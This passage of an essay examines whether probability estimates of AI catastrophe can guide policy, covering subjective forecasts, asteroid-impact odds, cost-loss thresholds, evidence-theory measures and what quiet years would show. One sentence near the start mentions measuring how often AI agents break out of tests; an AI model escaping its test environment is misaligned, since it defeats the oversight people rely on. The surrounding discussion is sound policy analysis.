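The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment, which nobody can check against earlier extinctions, even if the forecaster has thought hard about the question. A sceptic who doesn't share her intuitions has no reason to accept her number, and stating it as 10% makes a guess look like a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such numbers don't give a government a legitimate basis for costly restrictions. They don't object to using the numbers in research or private decisions. Narayanan advises the expert panel whose figures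 appear above.

The first step of this argument is stronger for the overall probability of catastrophe than for its parts. *Forecasting AI Overview* describes an attempt to build a reference class from past catastrophes and extinctions, which is a starting point at best, for the reason Narayanan and Kapoor give. But researchers can measure how often AI agents break out of tests, or whether safeguards stop them. A government can show that evidence to a sceptic, and could use it to justify security rules for AI developers without estimating the chance of extinction.

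### The changing odds of an asteroid impact

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids because physics provides the missing theory. Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and found that it might hit the Earth in 2032. NASA's estimate of the probability of impact rose to 3.1% on 18 February 2025 and fell to 0.004% by 24 February.

A simplified calculation shows why the estimate rose before it fell. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide. Early observations might show only that the asteroid will cross a line 1.27 million kilometres long that includes the Earth. If every point on the line is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. Better observations might shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. A few more observations may rule out the part of the line that includes the Earth, and the chance falls almost to zero.

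Astronomers could repeat each other's calculations with the same observations, so no one had to trust an astronomer's intuition. They also knew in advance what further data would settle the question. AIRO's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 cannot be checked in this way. The forecast from 10 September 2026 was 6%, but Harford, writing on 23 September, gave the figure as less than 5%. If the models did change their answers in those two weeks, outsiders would have no measurements from which to calculate whether the change was justified.

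Laws also have no effect on asteroids. Malcolm Sharpe, in a reader's comment on AI Snake Oil, points out that we can calculate how likely an impact is if nobody tries to prevent it, then decide whether to act. AI depends on human activity, and companies make their systems more controllable anyway because customers want reliable products. This makes it hard to say what doing nothing about AI risk would mean.

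A low forecast of catastrophe is easy to misread if it depends on governments acting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some members of the expert panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before AI could kill 10% of humanity, and their low probabilities reflect that expectation. If an official used those probabilities to argue successfully against such laws, the reason they were low would no longer hold. Forecasters can avoid this confusion by giving a separate probability for each specified policy, though these would still be matters of judgment.

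### Replies to the objection

A government that rejects every estimate still has to decide what to do. Telling the Future notes that any decision includes an implicit forecast. The cost-loss rule shows what that forecast would be. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion a year and would prevent half of the expected loss from an AI catastrophe. Killing 10% of humanity means 800 million deaths. At $5 million per death, the loss is $4,000 trillion, and the safeguard is worth buying if the annual probability is above

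$10 billion / (0.5 × $4,000 trillion) = 1 in 200,000.

A government that declines to buy the safeguard is acting as if the risk were below that threshold or the safeguard would not work. Doubt about the safeguard is often the better reason to decline. If the safeguard would prevent only 1% of the expected loss, the threshold rises to one in 4,000, or 0.025%, which is higher than the models' forecast of 0.01% for the first 12 months. People who disagree about P(doom) may therefore learn more by examining how well the safeguard works.

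This reply shows that a government can't avoid judging the risk, but it doesn't make any particular probability estimate legitimate. When the loss is this large, the rule would justify almost any precaution on the basis of a tiny probability that nobody can check. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to resist that, but their standard also applies to people who want fewer restrictions. Aryeh Englander, another reader commenting on AI Snake Oil, argues that if forecasts are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary. He accepts that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thinks they should also do good if it is high.

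Numbers are also useful because two people who both call AI "a serious risk" may disagree far more than they realise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants, some concerned about AI and others sceptical. The concerned group put the risk to humanity by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Their discussions showed some of the reasons for this gap. The concerned group gave weight to cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out a less intelligent one, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes usually happen slowly.

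Exchanging numbers can also replace this kind of discussion. Harford asks whether sharing estimates of P(doom) starts the important conversations or helps people avoid them. He recalls a maker of mainframe computers that had carefully forecast the demand for computing power but had not considered whether customers would want laptops instead. The forecast might have been accurate and still useless to the company. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends examining the paths to a catastrophe. That advice is compatible with forecasting, since people can estimate the probability of each step on a path, as safety engineers do for reactors.

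### Belief and plausibility

People who give the same probability may have very different evidence for it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests recording that difference with two measures from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

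Lohn illustrates Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you assumed that the hidden sides were like the visible ones, you would give a probability of 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 shows how much you don't know about the hidden sides.

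For AI risk, an expert would divide 100% among certainty of a catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability from the first two alone, as C/(C + N). Two experts can then give the same probability for opposite reasons:

| | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed expert | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
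| Expert with little evidence | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 25% | 99.7% |

The second expert has almost no evidence either way. More research might change her answer completely, so a government should value new information more when the estimate comes from her.

The method can also show what forecasters disagree about. Lohn cites estimates of 25% from concerned forecasters and 0.1% from sceptical ones, a 250-fold difference. Both groups could have the same Belief in a catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics were 49.95% certain that none would happen and the concerned group were only 0.15% certain. Their disagreement would then be only about the evidence for safety. The discussions in the adversarial collaboration suggest that the groups disagreed about both the evidence for catastrophe and the evidence for safety, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle this.

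Combining several experts is more difficult. Suppose one is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another 20%. The result depends on what they mean by the rest and on how the analyst treats contradictions between them:

| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, discarding contradictions (Dempster's rule) | 4.2% | 4.2% |
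| Certainty of no catastrophe, counting contradictions as ignorance (Yager's rule) | 3% | 32% |

In the first row, the two experts offer separate reasons to expect a catastrophe, and the chance that at least one reason holds is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%. In the second row, the weight on both experts pointing to a catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and the weight on both pointing to safety is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. Dempster's rule excludes the cases in which they contradict each other, which leaves 0.03/(0.03 + 0.68), or 4.2%. Yager's rule treats those cases as ignorance, so its Belief is lower and its Plausibility is much higher.

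All three results assume that the experts have independent evidence. If both experts had read the same articles, multiplying would count that evidence twice, and an analyst should use a method closer to averaging. The same is true of AIRO's four models. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and conflicting results, and that people may be no better at estimating Belief than at estimating probability.

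The measures are also hard to use for decisions. If a safeguard is worth buying only when the probability of catastrophe is above 5%, a planner can't tell from a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32% whether to buy it. An expert who reports a Belief near zero and a Plausibility near 100% can never be wrong, and a government could use the second figure to justify almost anything. Lohn's practical recommendation, which avoids most of these problems, is that officials keep asking for a probability and then ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. Those questions take little effort to ask, and the answers would help an official decide whether to act or to pay for more research first.

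### How little ten quiet years would show

A decade without a catastrophe would do little to settle disagreements about the annual risk. Suppose one forecaster puts that risk at 0.5% and another at 2%. The first forecast implies a probability of 0.995¹⁰, or 95.1%, that ten years pass without a catastrophe, and the second implies 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%. Such a decade would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 95.1/81.7, or 1.16. Someone who had considered the two estimates equally likely to be right would raise their probability for the lower one from 50% to 54%. It would take almost 200 years without a catastrophe for the odds to reach 20 to 1.

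The published forecasts are just as hard to tell apart. If no AI catastrophe happens by 2050, this will favour the experts' 2% forecast over AIRO's 6% by a factor of only 1.04 (0.98/0.94). Against a 25% forecast for the same date, the factor would still be only 1.31. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, but it would come too late to guide prevention.

Smaller events can provide evidence sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, and the median member of the public said 35%. Such an event would favour the experts' forecast by a factor of 1.8, while its absence through 2050 would favour the public's by 1.7. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happened, would happen by 2031, which implies a probability of about 16% by then.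 AIRO also includes harms below the level of a global catastrophe, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Its lowest thresholds should be the first to produce a record that can be checked.

Forecasters with a good record on these events might still be unreliable on extinction, since accuracy on short-run questions has so far not shown whose long-run views to trust. Near misses would be more relevant evidence if forecasters said in advance how many they expected. Suppose the forecaster who puts the annual risk of catastrophe at 2% expects a serious near miss in one year out of five, and the one who puts it at 0.5% expects one in 20. Ten years without a near miss would then favour the lower estimate by a factor of 0.95¹⁰/0.8¹⁰, or 5.6, compared with 1.16 for ten years without a catastrophe. But the forecasters would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a near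 miss, and AI developers would have to report every one.
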